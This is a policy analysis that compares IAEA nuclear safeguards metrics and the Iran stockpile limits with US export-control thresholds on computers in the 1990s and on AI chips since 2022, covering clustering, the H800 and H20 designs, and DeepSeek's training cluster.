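The significant quantity (SQ) changes abruptly at 20 percent enrichment. A stock of 380 kilograms at 19.75 percent is one SQ, but the same weight at 20 percent is three. The step exists because the IAEA adopted the 20 percent line and set a separate figure for the material on each side, not because any property of the uranium changes threefold there. The limit in the 1954 US formula, by contrast, fell gradually between 10 and 20 percent.

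One SQ of LEU can be enriched into about three SQs of HEU, so the larger figure for LEU is not an allowance for uranium-235 lost during further enrichment. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group, calculated that 375 kilograms of 20 percent uranium, which he counted as one SQ of LEU, would yield 79 to 80 kilograms at 93.5 percent, or three SQs of HEU. One SQ of reactor fuel at 5 percent enrichment would yield about 2.9 SQs of HEU if the tails retained 0.25 percent uranium-235.

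A government that diverted one SQ of LEU and enriched it further would have material for about three weapons by the IAEA's measure. The higher threshold for LEU makes sense only because enrichment takes time and gives inspectors an extra chance to catch it. This reasoning is weaker for a country that already has many centrifuges, but the IAEA uses the same 75 kilograms everywhere.

### Effective kilograms

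The effective kilogram, the IAEA's other measure, changes smoothly at 20 percent because it multiplies weight by the square of the enrichment. If a stock contains *m* kilograms of uranium-235 at enrichment *x*, its total weight is *m*/*x*, and so

effective kilograms = (*m*/*x*) × *x*² = *m* × *x*

Each kilogram of uranium-235 counts in proportion to the enrichment of the uranium containing it. The two measures compare as follows for 50 kilograms of uranium-235.

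| Enrichment | Total uranium, kg | Effective kilograms | SQs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 20 percent | 250 | 10 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 56 | 45 | 2 |

Per kilogram of uranium-235, the effective kilogram gives 90 percent enriched uranium four and a half times the weight of 20 percent enriched uranium, while the SQ treats them as equal. Near the 20 percent line, the two measures can rank quantities of material in opposite order, because one SQ is almost 15 effective kilograms at 19.75 percent enrichment but only 5 at 20 percent.

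The IAEA uses the effective kilogram for a different purpose than the significant quantity. It calls any place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material a "facility", and a place that uses less a "location outside facilities". One effective kilogram is equal to 1 kilogram of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

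A threshold like this gives people a reason to keep many small stocks. The IAEA can group several minor locations in one country into a single "catch-all" area and keep one account for all of them. A government may ask the IAEA to exempt limited amounts of material from inspection, but the exemption ends if the government wants to store or process that material together with inspected material.

US officials do not discount weaker chips in this way when they add up total processing performance (TPP). About three A100s have the same TPP as one H100. If officials weighted TPP by the quality of the chip, as the effective kilogram weights uranium-235 by the enrichment of the uranium, those three A100s would together count for about a third of an H100.

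A discount this steep would probably be a mistake for chips. Uranium enriched to 5 percent needs a great deal of separative work before anyone can use it in a weapon, whereas a buyer can use A100s as soon as they are networked, with some loss of efficiency. A sensible discount for weaker chips would match that loss.

### Diversion in small steps

If inspectors look for the loss of one SQ, a government could try to take less than one SQ at a time. The IAEA calls this "protracted diversion", as opposed to the "abrupt diversion" of a whole SQ at once. Its main defence is bookkeeping. At each stocktake the operator works out how much material is unaccounted for, usually abbreviated to MUF:

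MUF = (*P*B + *X* − *Y*) − *P*E

*P*B is the stock at the beginning of the period, *X* is everything that came in, *Y* is everything that went out, and *P*E is the stock at the end. The part in brackets is the stock that should be there according to the books. Ten removals of 2.5 kilograms leave the same gap as one removal of 25 kilograms, so a thief gains nothing by splitting up a theft within a period. Inspectors can also add the gaps from several periods together, in case somebody is taking a little each year.

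Splitting the removals between sites is harder to deal with, because the inspection goal applies to each site separately. A government that took half an SQ from each of four plants would have two SQs, although no single plant would have lost the amount inspectors aim to detect. It could also hide a gap during an inspection by bringing in material from another site, which the IAEA lists among known methods of concealment. Planning safeguards for the country as a whole partly addresses this.

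The bookkeeping works best for things inspectors can count. At most reactors the fuel comes in sealed, numbered assemblies, so the unaccounted amount should be zero, and any other result means something is wrong. At plants that handle powder, liquid or gas, the unaccounted amount is almost never zero, because some material sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects a standard error, relative to the material handled, of 0.2 percent at an enrichment plant, 0.3 percent at a plant making uranium fuel, and 1 percent at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel.

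At a large plant, even these small percentages can amount to a lot of material. Suppose a fuel factory handles 500 tonnes of uranium at 5 percent enrichment between stocktakes. That contains 25 tonnes of uranium-235, so a standard error of 0.3 percent is 75 kilograms, or one SQ. If the errors are normally distributed, a loss must be nearly three times the standard error for inspectors to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it while keeping the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent or less. From the books alone, they could therefore detect only losses of around three SQs or more with that confidence.

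Diverted plutonium is harder to detect because its SQ is smaller and its measurement error is larger. Cochran considered a small pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1 percent of the fuel is plutonium, so the plant handles roughly 800 kilograms of it a year. The unexplained difference is typically 0.5 to 1 percent of that, or half an SQ to one SQ. Some commercial plants are ten times as large. Cochran concluded that a government with a large plant could divert an SQ in about a month without being detected, unless somebody informed on it.

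His estimate is based on accounting, but inspectors also use seals, cameras and surprise visits. Operators can also balance their material accounts more often. The error grows with the amount of material handled, so a shorter accounting period has a smaller error, which makes a missing SQ easier to detect. Even so, measurement alone cannot meet the goal of detecting one missing SQ at the largest plants.

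An AI chip is much more like a fuel assembly than like powder. Both are separate objects that an official can number and count, so a register of chips would not have measurement error. It could still fail if somebody moved the chips or lied about who was using them.

### Disputes over the values

A group of technical experts advising the IAEA proposed the SQ values in 1977. According to Cochran, the group carefully described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging their effectiveness. The IAEA accepted the values on that basis and still uses them.

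NRDC, Cochran's organisation, argued that the values for plutonium and HEU had no valid technical basis and proposed cutting them to about one-eighth. It said a government with skilled designers would need much less material than the IAEA assumed. The US Department of Energy also uses a lower figure for plutonium, 4 kilograms instead of 8, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

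Cochran also thought 7 to 10 days was a reasonable estimate for turning metal into weapon parts, and he was puzzled that the IAEA gave itself a month to notice the loss. He considered both periods far too short for diplomats to act. There would barely be time for IAEA staff to report to their governing board, let alone for the board to take the matter to the UN Security Council. If he was right, checking HEU and plutonium more often would help only modestly, and the better protection is for a country not to hold them at all.

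George Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) explains why the values are hard to change. Moore was responding to Lyman's article on the declassified cable about HALEU, which described an SQ as roughly the amount needed for a weapon like the one dropped on Nagasaki. He objected to that description and to the common belief that an SQ is the least amount needed for a weapon. He stressed that if the IAEA halved the figure for plutonium, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and member governments would have to pay for it. Moore regards the agency as chronically short of money, so a change to the values becomes a political quarrel.

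Moore does not claim that the present values are right. He writes that the system arguably has a gap if a government could divert enough material for a weapon while staying below one SQ, and that the IAEA should keep reviewing whether the risk has become too great. By his reasoning, NRDC's proposal would require about eight times as many inspections of plutonium and HEU. More inspections would not be enough at large plants, where measurement error is already comparable to or larger than the existing SQ.

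Some of the critics Moore cites object instead that the values are uneven. They think the IAEA may control some materials too loosely and others more tightly than the danger justifies, so revising the values could make inspections more effective and save money. This seems more promising than cutting all of them, since it would not require a much larger budget.

The critics are probably right that 8 and 25 kilograms are too high for a skilled government. But the SQ also has to be an amount that inspectors can look for with the staff, instruments and access they have, and lowering it would not by itself give them more.

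### The 2015 Iran agreement

The SQ helps inspectors notice when material goes missing, but it does not limit how much a country may own. In 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed on a limit of that kind. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process, enriched to at most 3.67 percent. That amount contained about 203 kilograms of uranium and at most 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, or a tenth of an SQ. The agreement also barred Iran from enriching any uranium above 3.67 percent and allowed it to enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type.

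The agreement needed all three limits because a country can enrich its stock further. A limit on enrichment alone would have let Iran accumulate any amount of 3.67 percent uranium, for which most of the separative work needed to reach 90 percent has already been done. This follows from the standard formula, assuming tails of 0.25 percent.

| Enrichment reached | Share of the separative work already done |
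|---|---|
| 5 percent | 72 percent |
| 20 percent | 91 percent |
| 60 percent | 98 percent |

A country with a large stock at 5 percent has therefore already done most of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium, and the number of centrifuges it has determines how long the rest takes. A country with a small stock and few centrifuges would have to start almost from natural uranium and enrich it slowly.

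The limit on centrifuges also mattered because an enrichment capacity too small to be useful for electricity can be large for weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), a US research group, estimated Iran's installed capacity in late 2024 at about 52,900 SWU a year. That is well under half of what one large power reactor needs for its fuel, but about ten times the 5,000 SWU that the physicist Marvin Miller, quoted by Cochran, thought sufficient for 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium. A limit that leaves room for even a modest power industry therefore allows far too much capacity to be safe, and the 2015 agreement did not try to leave that room.

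The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Iran drew heavily on its stock of 2 to 5 percent uranium to make uranium at nearly 20 percent and at 60 percent. The limits had been meant to prevent this use of stored LEU to make HEU.

The most enriched part of the stock grew from 274.8 kilograms in the IAEA's February report to 408.6 kilograms on 17 May 2025, according to a later IAEA report described by Fortune (2025). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that it had reached 440.9 kilograms by 13 June 2025, the day Israel began to attack Iran's nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of that. The report also estimates the amounts at lower enrichments, and the table below converts the amounts at every level into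 the IAEA's two measures. The conversions are upper limits, because the IAEA states only the highest enrichment in each group.

| Enriched up to | Uranium, kg | Uranium-235, kg | SQs | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2,391.1 | 48 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 5 percent | 6,024.4 | 301 | 4.0 | 15 |
| 20 percent | 184.1 | 37 | 0.5 or 1.5 | 7 |
| 60 percent | 440.9 | 265 | 10.6 | 159 |

The 5 percent stock held more uranium-235 than the 60 percent stock, yet it counts for less than half as many SQs and about a tenth as many effective kilograms. The stock enriched to up to 20 percent counts as half an SQ if it is slightly below 20 percent and one and a half if it is exactly 20 percent. The threshold causes this difference, since the material would be nearly identical in both cases. The 10.6 SQs in the 60 percent stock agree with the usual description in the press. The Associated Press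 (2025) reported that Iran could use that stock to build as many as ten bombs if it chose to. Iran has long denied that it wants nuclear weapons.

Inspectors have not seen this stock since the attacks. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June 2025, and both countries attacked again from 28 February 2026. In its June 2026 report, the IAEA said it could not give any information on the stock's current size, composition or location. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency had been shut out of Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it also could not say how many centrifuges Iran had. It therefore could not verify any of the three things that the 2015 agreement limited.

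The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November in which the agency still could not locate the 440.9 kilograms, or another 8,599.6 kilograms at lower enrichments. Iran maintained that it did not have to accept full inspection while the United States was threatening to attack it. The IAEA's standard goal for uranium like the 60 percent stock was to detect the loss of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 within a month. By November, it had been unable to check more than ten times that amount for seventeen months.

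## Export limits on computers in the 1990s

IAEA inspectors give low-enriched uranium less weight than highly enriched uranium, but US export officials in the 1990s gave networks of weaker computers no weight at all. They scored each computer separately and required a licence if its score was above the limit for the buyer's country. A buyer could order any number of computers below the limit and link them together, and by 2000 such clusters had scores more than twice the limit for a single machine exported to China.

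### One score for each machine

The score, composite theoretical performance (CTP), was a peak rate in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated it from a computer's design, without testing how fast it ran real programs. They had to include operations on short numbers, which are of little use in scientific work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), which ended the use of CTP, estimates that including these operations overstated the scientific capability of cheap machines by up to a factor of two.

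The formula combined the processors in a machine into one score, which could be somewhat less than the sum of their individual scores. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, put one Intel Itanium processor at 6,500 MTOPS and a server with 32 of them at 190,000, compared with 208,000 by simple addition. Officials also scored circuit boards designed to work together by their combined performance, according to *Category 4*, a copy of the US control list from about 2001. An exporter therefore could not avoid the limit by shipping a supercomputer in pieces. But ordinary computers joined by a standard network such as Ethernet counted only as the fastest one.

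In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Licence limit in January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Australia | None |
| 2 | South America, South Africa | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Exports essentially banned |

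The two limits in tier 3 worked only if exporters knew who would use the machine. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and how a machine built by Sun Microsystems turned up at a Chinese military research institute. In 1997 Congress required exporters to give notice before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials to inspect it after delivery. By January 2002 officials were about 700 inspections behind, partly because the backlog included computers that no longer exceeded the limit.

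### How the limit rose

The civilian limit for China and the rest of tier 3 stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold over the next two and a half.

| Date | Limit, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195, before the tiers existed |
| 1994 | 1,500, before the tiers existed |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
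| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers in tier 3 rose to 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, and this separate limit ended in August 2000. The tier 2 limit reached 45,000 MTOPS the same month, and tier 2 merged with tier 1 in January 2001.

In *Export Controls* (2000), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explained how officials had chosen the limit of 28,000 MTOPS. The officials asked what the industry expected to sell in large numbers over the next six months. The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected a 6,100 MTOPS processor that autumn and an eight-processor computer scoring 26,000 early in 2001. Officials set the limit slightly above that computer's score. In 2002 they did much the same, setting the new limit at 190,000 MTOPS, the score of the 32-processor Itanium server.

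The limit therefore followed the market and had little to do with what a foreign army could do with a computer. By law, the president had to tell Congress about every military use that a higher limit would make possible. GAO found that his August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses on machines up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of the 172, 47 ran on machines between the old limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) also found the justification for the January 2002 increase inadequate.

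Officials had some excuse for raising the limit, because a fixed limit soon covers ordinary goods. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for China under the 1996 rules.

### Ordinary computers in clusters

Officials could raise the limit when faster processors made it outdated. Clustering was a harder problem because buyers could combine machines that needed no licence and exceed the limit, wherever it was set.

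Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, confirmed in February 2000 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, and some of the software was free on the internet. Livermore's analysts warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". GAO's report shows one such cluster at Clemson University in South Carolina and another at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. A second Indian centre, which the United States had already listed as a weapons-proliferation risk, was advertising clusters of its own design.

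GAO concluded that the system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines. Its main comparison was between a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS and a limit of 28,000. But GAO explained in the same report that adding up the scores in a cluster is inaccurate, because the total leaves out the time the computers spend sharing out work and exchanging results. Livermore estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. If that means a third as much useful work for the same score, a 70,000 MTOPS cluster was equivalent to about 23,000 MTOPS on demanding tasks, below the limit. Its owner could add more computers without a licence, however, so GAO's conclusion was probably right even if its comparison was too simple.

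Clusters also had weaknesses that more hardware would not fix. Some problems cannot be divided into parts that computers can solve at the same time, and some battlefield uses need answers faster than a cluster can give them. Officials at Los Alamos said a cluster was harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would normally do. Livermore's analysts thought this would matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap.

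### Was there still a gap to control?

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), which set out how to judge whether an export limit could be useful. It compared the performance a foreign buyer could get despite the controls with the performance that the most important military uses required. A limit is useful only between those two levels. Once uncontrolled parts are good enough for all of those uses, requiring licences only reduces exporters' sales.

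In 1995 the gap between the computing power that could no longer be controlled and the power needed for important uses was already narrow. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (September 1998), the study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control and projected that this level would rise to about 7,000 in 1997. Some important uses needed about 7,000 MTOPS and others 10,000 or more, so any buyer would soon be able to get a computer powerful enough for the first group. In January 1996 the government set its limits at the same two figures, 7,000 for civilian buyers in tier 3 and 10,000 for tier 2.

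Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They set three conditions for effective controls: some important security problems must require powerful computers, some country of concern must be able to pursue those problems, and the computers must be controllable. They concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for powerful computers, but uses that strongly met all three conditions were getting harder to find.

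Many important uses needed surprisingly little computing power. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite the well-known example of the F-22 fighter, which engineers designed on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. From 1996, any buyer in tier 3 could get that much computing power without a licence. Other uses needed more than computing power. Simulating a nuclear explosion, for example, also takes data from real tests, and the few countries that have this data guard it. The second condition was also hard to check. Goodman and his co-authors asked US security agencies which countries could make productive use of such computers, and received few answers.

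GAO collected twelve ideas for improving the controls. The simplest was to count processors instead of rating their performance, but the industry could not agree on what a processor was. Another was to rate a computer by the number of processors it could hold, so that a machine sold with one processor and three empty slots would count as having four. This would have accounted for upgrades, but buyers could still have linked several machines. Livermore suggested raising the limit to the performance that clusters could reach, which would at least have been consistent. Remote monitoring would have required the buyer's cooperation, and officials said it could not reveal what a computer was being used for.

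Controlling the links between computers would have been the most direct way to limit clustering. The control list covered equipment made to connect computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes a second, but gigabit Ethernet, a common way to build a cluster, carries at most a tenth of that. Officials thought a stricter limit would be extremely difficult to enforce because factories around the world made cheap networking equipment. Industry representatives thought only some of the most advanced equipment could be controlled, because it was proprietary and buyers relied on the manufacturer's support.

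The 1954 formula had limited each country's uranium, but none of the twelve ideas would have limited the total computing power that a country could import. Officials had little chance of tracking that total when the relevant items included personal computers.

In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because nobody had a meaningful measure to base them on, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. An expert commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reached the same conclusion that April. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law.

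### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which it had proposed with Japan. The 40 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, had agreed to the change the previous December. APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind that scientific computing relies on. For each processor, an exporter multiplies the peak rate *R* by a weight *W*, and then adds the results:

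APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which performs the same operation on a row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other. The US government chose these weights because vector supercomputers came much closer to their peak rate on the tasks it cared about. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second, and the new limit was 0.75 WT. A machine with ordinary processors could therefore have a peak rate of 2.5 trillion operations per second before its export required a licence, while a vector machine could have only about 0.83 trillion.

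Officials continued to treat clusters as they had before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives worked examples for several machines, including two that use processors of the same speed, each scoring 0.00156 WT.

| Machine | Processors | APP, WT | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers joined by Ethernet, four processors in each | Any number | 0.00624 | 0.8 percent |
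| Cray XT3 | 1,024 | 1.6 | 213 percent |
| Cray XT3 | 4,096 | 6.4 | 852 percent |

A buyer could therefore link 256 of these servers to match the smaller Cray's processor count without coming near the limit. The Cray counted in full because its manufacturer had designed a special network for it. APP's threshold for how well processors were connected depended on the type of network, not its speed. InfiniBand was exempt along with Ethernet because both were standard networks, even though InfiniBand was faster.

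The Bureau of Industry and Security did this deliberately. It said it had set the limit to reflect what China could already build, and cited Chinese clusters on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. It wanted to keep controlling specialised machines and stop controlling the rest. That seems a reasonable response to the reviews, since the specialised machines had few makers and did some jobs that clusters could not.

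Applicants for a licence to export a computer must still state its APP, according to CustomsMobile, whose copy of the regulations was last checked for updates in August 2026. APP would be a poor measure for AI chips, because a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero, even if it is very fast at the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic common in AI. Total processing performance (TPP), the later measure for chips, counts those shorter formats again.

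### How far the precedent carries

The clusters of 2000 got around the limit because their processors were freely available. Companies expected to make tens of thousands of these processors a month, and in January 2003 the United States stopped requiring licences for most exports of general-purpose microprocessors, even though it was still trying to control the assembled machines. Far fewer companies make the leading AI chips. A government that limits exports of these chips is controlling the component itself, so a buyer that wants to build a cluster has to use weaker chips, make its own or smuggle the better ones.

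AI training also depends more on the links between processors. Much of the work on a 1990s cluster consisted of hundreds of separate problems, which the computers could solve with little communication, whereas chips that train one large model together have to communicate throughout. This makes the most advanced networking equipment more important, and industry representatives in 2000 considered that equipment the most controllable part of the market. The need for constant communication raises the cost of combining weaker chips but does not prevent it.

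An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which reviewed US export controls as the Cold War ended, already called static thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. A fixed limit on AI chips will also lose its force if companies outside the controls learn to make chips as good as the ones it covers, even if few companies make them today.

Controls on AI have one advantage over the 1990s limits on computers. Designing a particular aircraft takes roughly the same amount of computation each year, so as computers improve, uncontrolled machines can eventually do it. But the computation used to train the most advanced AI models has kept growing. The gap that Goodman and his colleagues looked for could therefore persist for the newest models, even as older ones become possible to train on uncontrolled chips.

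## US limits on individual AI chips since 2022

In October 2022, the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China based on how fast a chip could compute and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) required a licence only for chips that reached the thresholds for both. Chips with slow links are harder to combine, so the data-exchange threshold addressed clusters more directly than the computer scores of the 1990s did.

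The processing threshold was a score of 4,800 on the measure that BIS later renamed total processing performance (TPP). A chip reached it with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100 scored about 5,000.

The interconnect threshold was a total of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), in both directions, over all of a chip's connections except those to its working memory. The threshold also covered chips that could reach that rate if reprogrammed, so a manufacturer could not comply just by changing a software setting.

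The rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid it by keeping a chip below either one. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, note that Nvidia designed its chips for China around the interconnect threshold. It slowed the links between chips on the A100 and H100 and sold the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that NVLink, Nvidia's connection between the chips in a server, runs at 400 GB/s on the H800, compared with 900 GB/s on the H100. Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. The H800 was as fast as the H100 on the shorter numbers that AI uses, so its processing score was about 15,800. This was more than three times the threshold, but the H800 still needed no licence.

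### DeepSeek's H800 cluster

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which it released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of servers with eight chips each. NVLink connected the chips within a server, and InfiniBand connected the servers. Each chip had its own InfiniBand adapter, which carried 400 gigabits a second (50 GB/s).

The network between the servers was therefore far slower than 600 GB/s, and the US threshold slowed only the links inside each server. In a cluster of 256 servers, much of the data has to travel between servers anyway.

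DeepSeek divided the work in ways that did not depend on fast links. It placed successive groups of the model's layers on different chips, so that each group only had to pass its results to the next. It avoided tensor parallelism, in which several chips split each layer's arithmetic and must exchange results at every layer. V3 is also a "mixture of experts", a model made of many specialised parts, of which only a few work on any given piece of text. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, but uses only 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers and sent each piece of text to the chips holding the experts it needed.

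This still requires a lot of communication. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data for one batch while computing on another, and the company reports that this communication overlapped completely with computation. They also wrote their own low-level code to move data between servers, partly because part of each chip has to manage the transfers and cannot do arithmetic at the same time.

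The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts the training at 2.788 million H800-hours, at a cost of about $5.5 million. On 2,048 chips that is 57 days. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Each chip therefore averaged about 330 trillion operations per second, a third of its peak on 16-bit numbers. Sastry and colleagues assumed 30 percent for training runs in general. The comparison somewhat overstates the H800's efficiency, because DeepSeek did part of the work on 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Even so, the slow links do not appear to have reduced DeepSeek's computing power much. They probably had a larger effect on engineering time, which the $5.5 million leaves out.

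One model is not enough to judge how well the interconnect threshold worked. V3's design suited slow links, and a developer who needed tensor parallelism would have lost more. But the threshold applied to every developer, and a capable team found a design that it barely affected.

### The revision of October 2023

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some chips the rule did not cover could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the interconnect threshold from the control on AI chips. In one reply to public comments, the bureau said that it "retains this parameter", but the new text of the control contains no data rate. On 23 October 2023, about seven months after Nvidia announced the H800, the government told the company to stop exporting the chip immediately.

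BIS kept the processing threshold of 4,800 and added a second measure, performance density, to control smaller chips as well. The table shows what the revised rule required for exports to China of chips designed or marketed for data centres.

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | Density 1.6 to 3.2 | Density 3.2 to 5.92 | Density 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
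| 1,600 to 2,400 | Free | Free | Notify | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Free | Notify | Notify | Licence |
| 4,800 or more | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |

"Notify" means the exporter must tell BIS at least 25 days before shipping, and BIS can object. BIS described the chips in this band as less powerful but useful for training large AI systems "by a sufficiently well-resourced actor". The phrase fits a buyer who can afford to combine many of them.

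BIS said the density measure was meant to stop buyers from getting around the rule with a "larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips which, if combined, would be equally powerful" (Federal Register, p. 73474).

Suppose a designer divides an H100 into eight equal chips. Each has a TPP of about 1,975, well below 4,800, but keeps the H100's density, which is above 5.92, so all eight still need a licence. If the designer divides it into ten, each has a TPP of 1,580 and doesn't need a licence. The density measure therefore extends the control down to chips about a tenth as powerful as an H100.

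A manufacturer cannot easily lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon, because the calculation counts only the area of logic chips made with three-dimensional transistors, which in practice means processes of about 16 nanometres or finer. It also excludes separate stacks of memory.

The table resembles the US uranium formula of 1954, under which the amount a country could hold fell as enrichment rose. Here the processing power that a chip may have without a licence or notice falls from 4,800 to 2,400 and then to 1,600 as the chip's density rises. Unlike the uranium formula, which limited a country's total, the chip rule applies to each chip separately.

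CSET suggests that BIS did not control every chip above 1,600 because that would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips, which the government did not want to restrict. Density separates new designs from old ones because newer chips generally do more arithmetic in less space. Newer chips also tend to use less energy per operation, which makes training cheaper.

Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, are exempt from some of these limits. They need no licence or notice if their total processing performance is below 4,800, whatever their performance density, and only notice if it is above 4,800. According to CSET, a socket for a high-bandwidth connection is a sign that a chip is meant for data centres. The speed of a chip's links therefore still matters indirectly, because a gaming chip with such a socket could lose the exemption.

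### Chips on one board and chips in one room

BIS closed off the simplest way of combining chips by requiring exporters to calculate TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board. CSET explains that export law defines an integrated circuit broadly enough to include several packaged chips bonded to one board. If a manufacturer puts four chips with a TPP of 1,500 each on a board, the board has a TPP of 6,000 and needs a licence. The same was true under the 2022 rule.

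If the manufacturer sells the four chips on separate boards, none of them needs a licence, and the buyer can connect them afterwards. A server containing them doesn't need a licence either. When exporters asked how the AI-chip rules related to the older limits on computers, BIS replied that the new rules for chips and for computers containing them depend on "the performance of a single chip", unlike adjusted peak performance, which adds up the performance of a computer's processors.

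The rule thus stops a manufacturer from building a powerful product out of weak parts, but it does not stop a customer from doing so. Officials scored computers in a similar way in the 1990s, adding up the performance of the circuit boards in a supercomputer but not of the machines in an Ethernet cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists preventing such combinations among the things that export controls assume but do not provide.

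On paper, a customer needs about ten chips just under the 1,600 line to match one H100:

15,800 / 1,600 ≈ 9.9

With gaming chips just under 4,800, it would take between three and four, though they would usually have slower links. Matching a newer chip such as Nvidia's B300, its most powerful in late 2025, would take about 38 chips just under 1,600, because the B300 has a TPP of roughly 60,000. In the 1990s officials kept raising the computer limit to keep up with the market. If officials leave a chip limit unchanged, the chips below it fall further behind each new generation, and a buyer needs more of them, unless the buyer can turn to a domestic supplier such as Huawei.

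### The H20

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 revision, shows why adding up TPP can mislead. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict chip controls. Its TPP is therefore 2,368, slightly below the 2,400 line. To avoid the notification band at that score, its density had to be below 3.2, so it must have more than 740 square millimetres of logic silicon (2,368 / 3.2). Nvidia took a large chip of the H100's generation and gave it much less processing power.

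It takes almost seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100. But the Institute for Progress, citing a November 2023 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says a single H20 is about 20 percent faster than an H100 at inference (running a finished model).

The reason is that a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each new token of an answer, but does only about two operations with each parameter. It spends most of its time waiting for the memory, so faster processors would help little. In training, the chip handles many tokens for each parameter it reads, so its processing speed matters much more. Nvidia cut the H20's processing speed but kept its fast memory. The 20 percent varies with how the chip is used, since a chip that serves many users at once also reuses each parameter it reads and needs more processing power.

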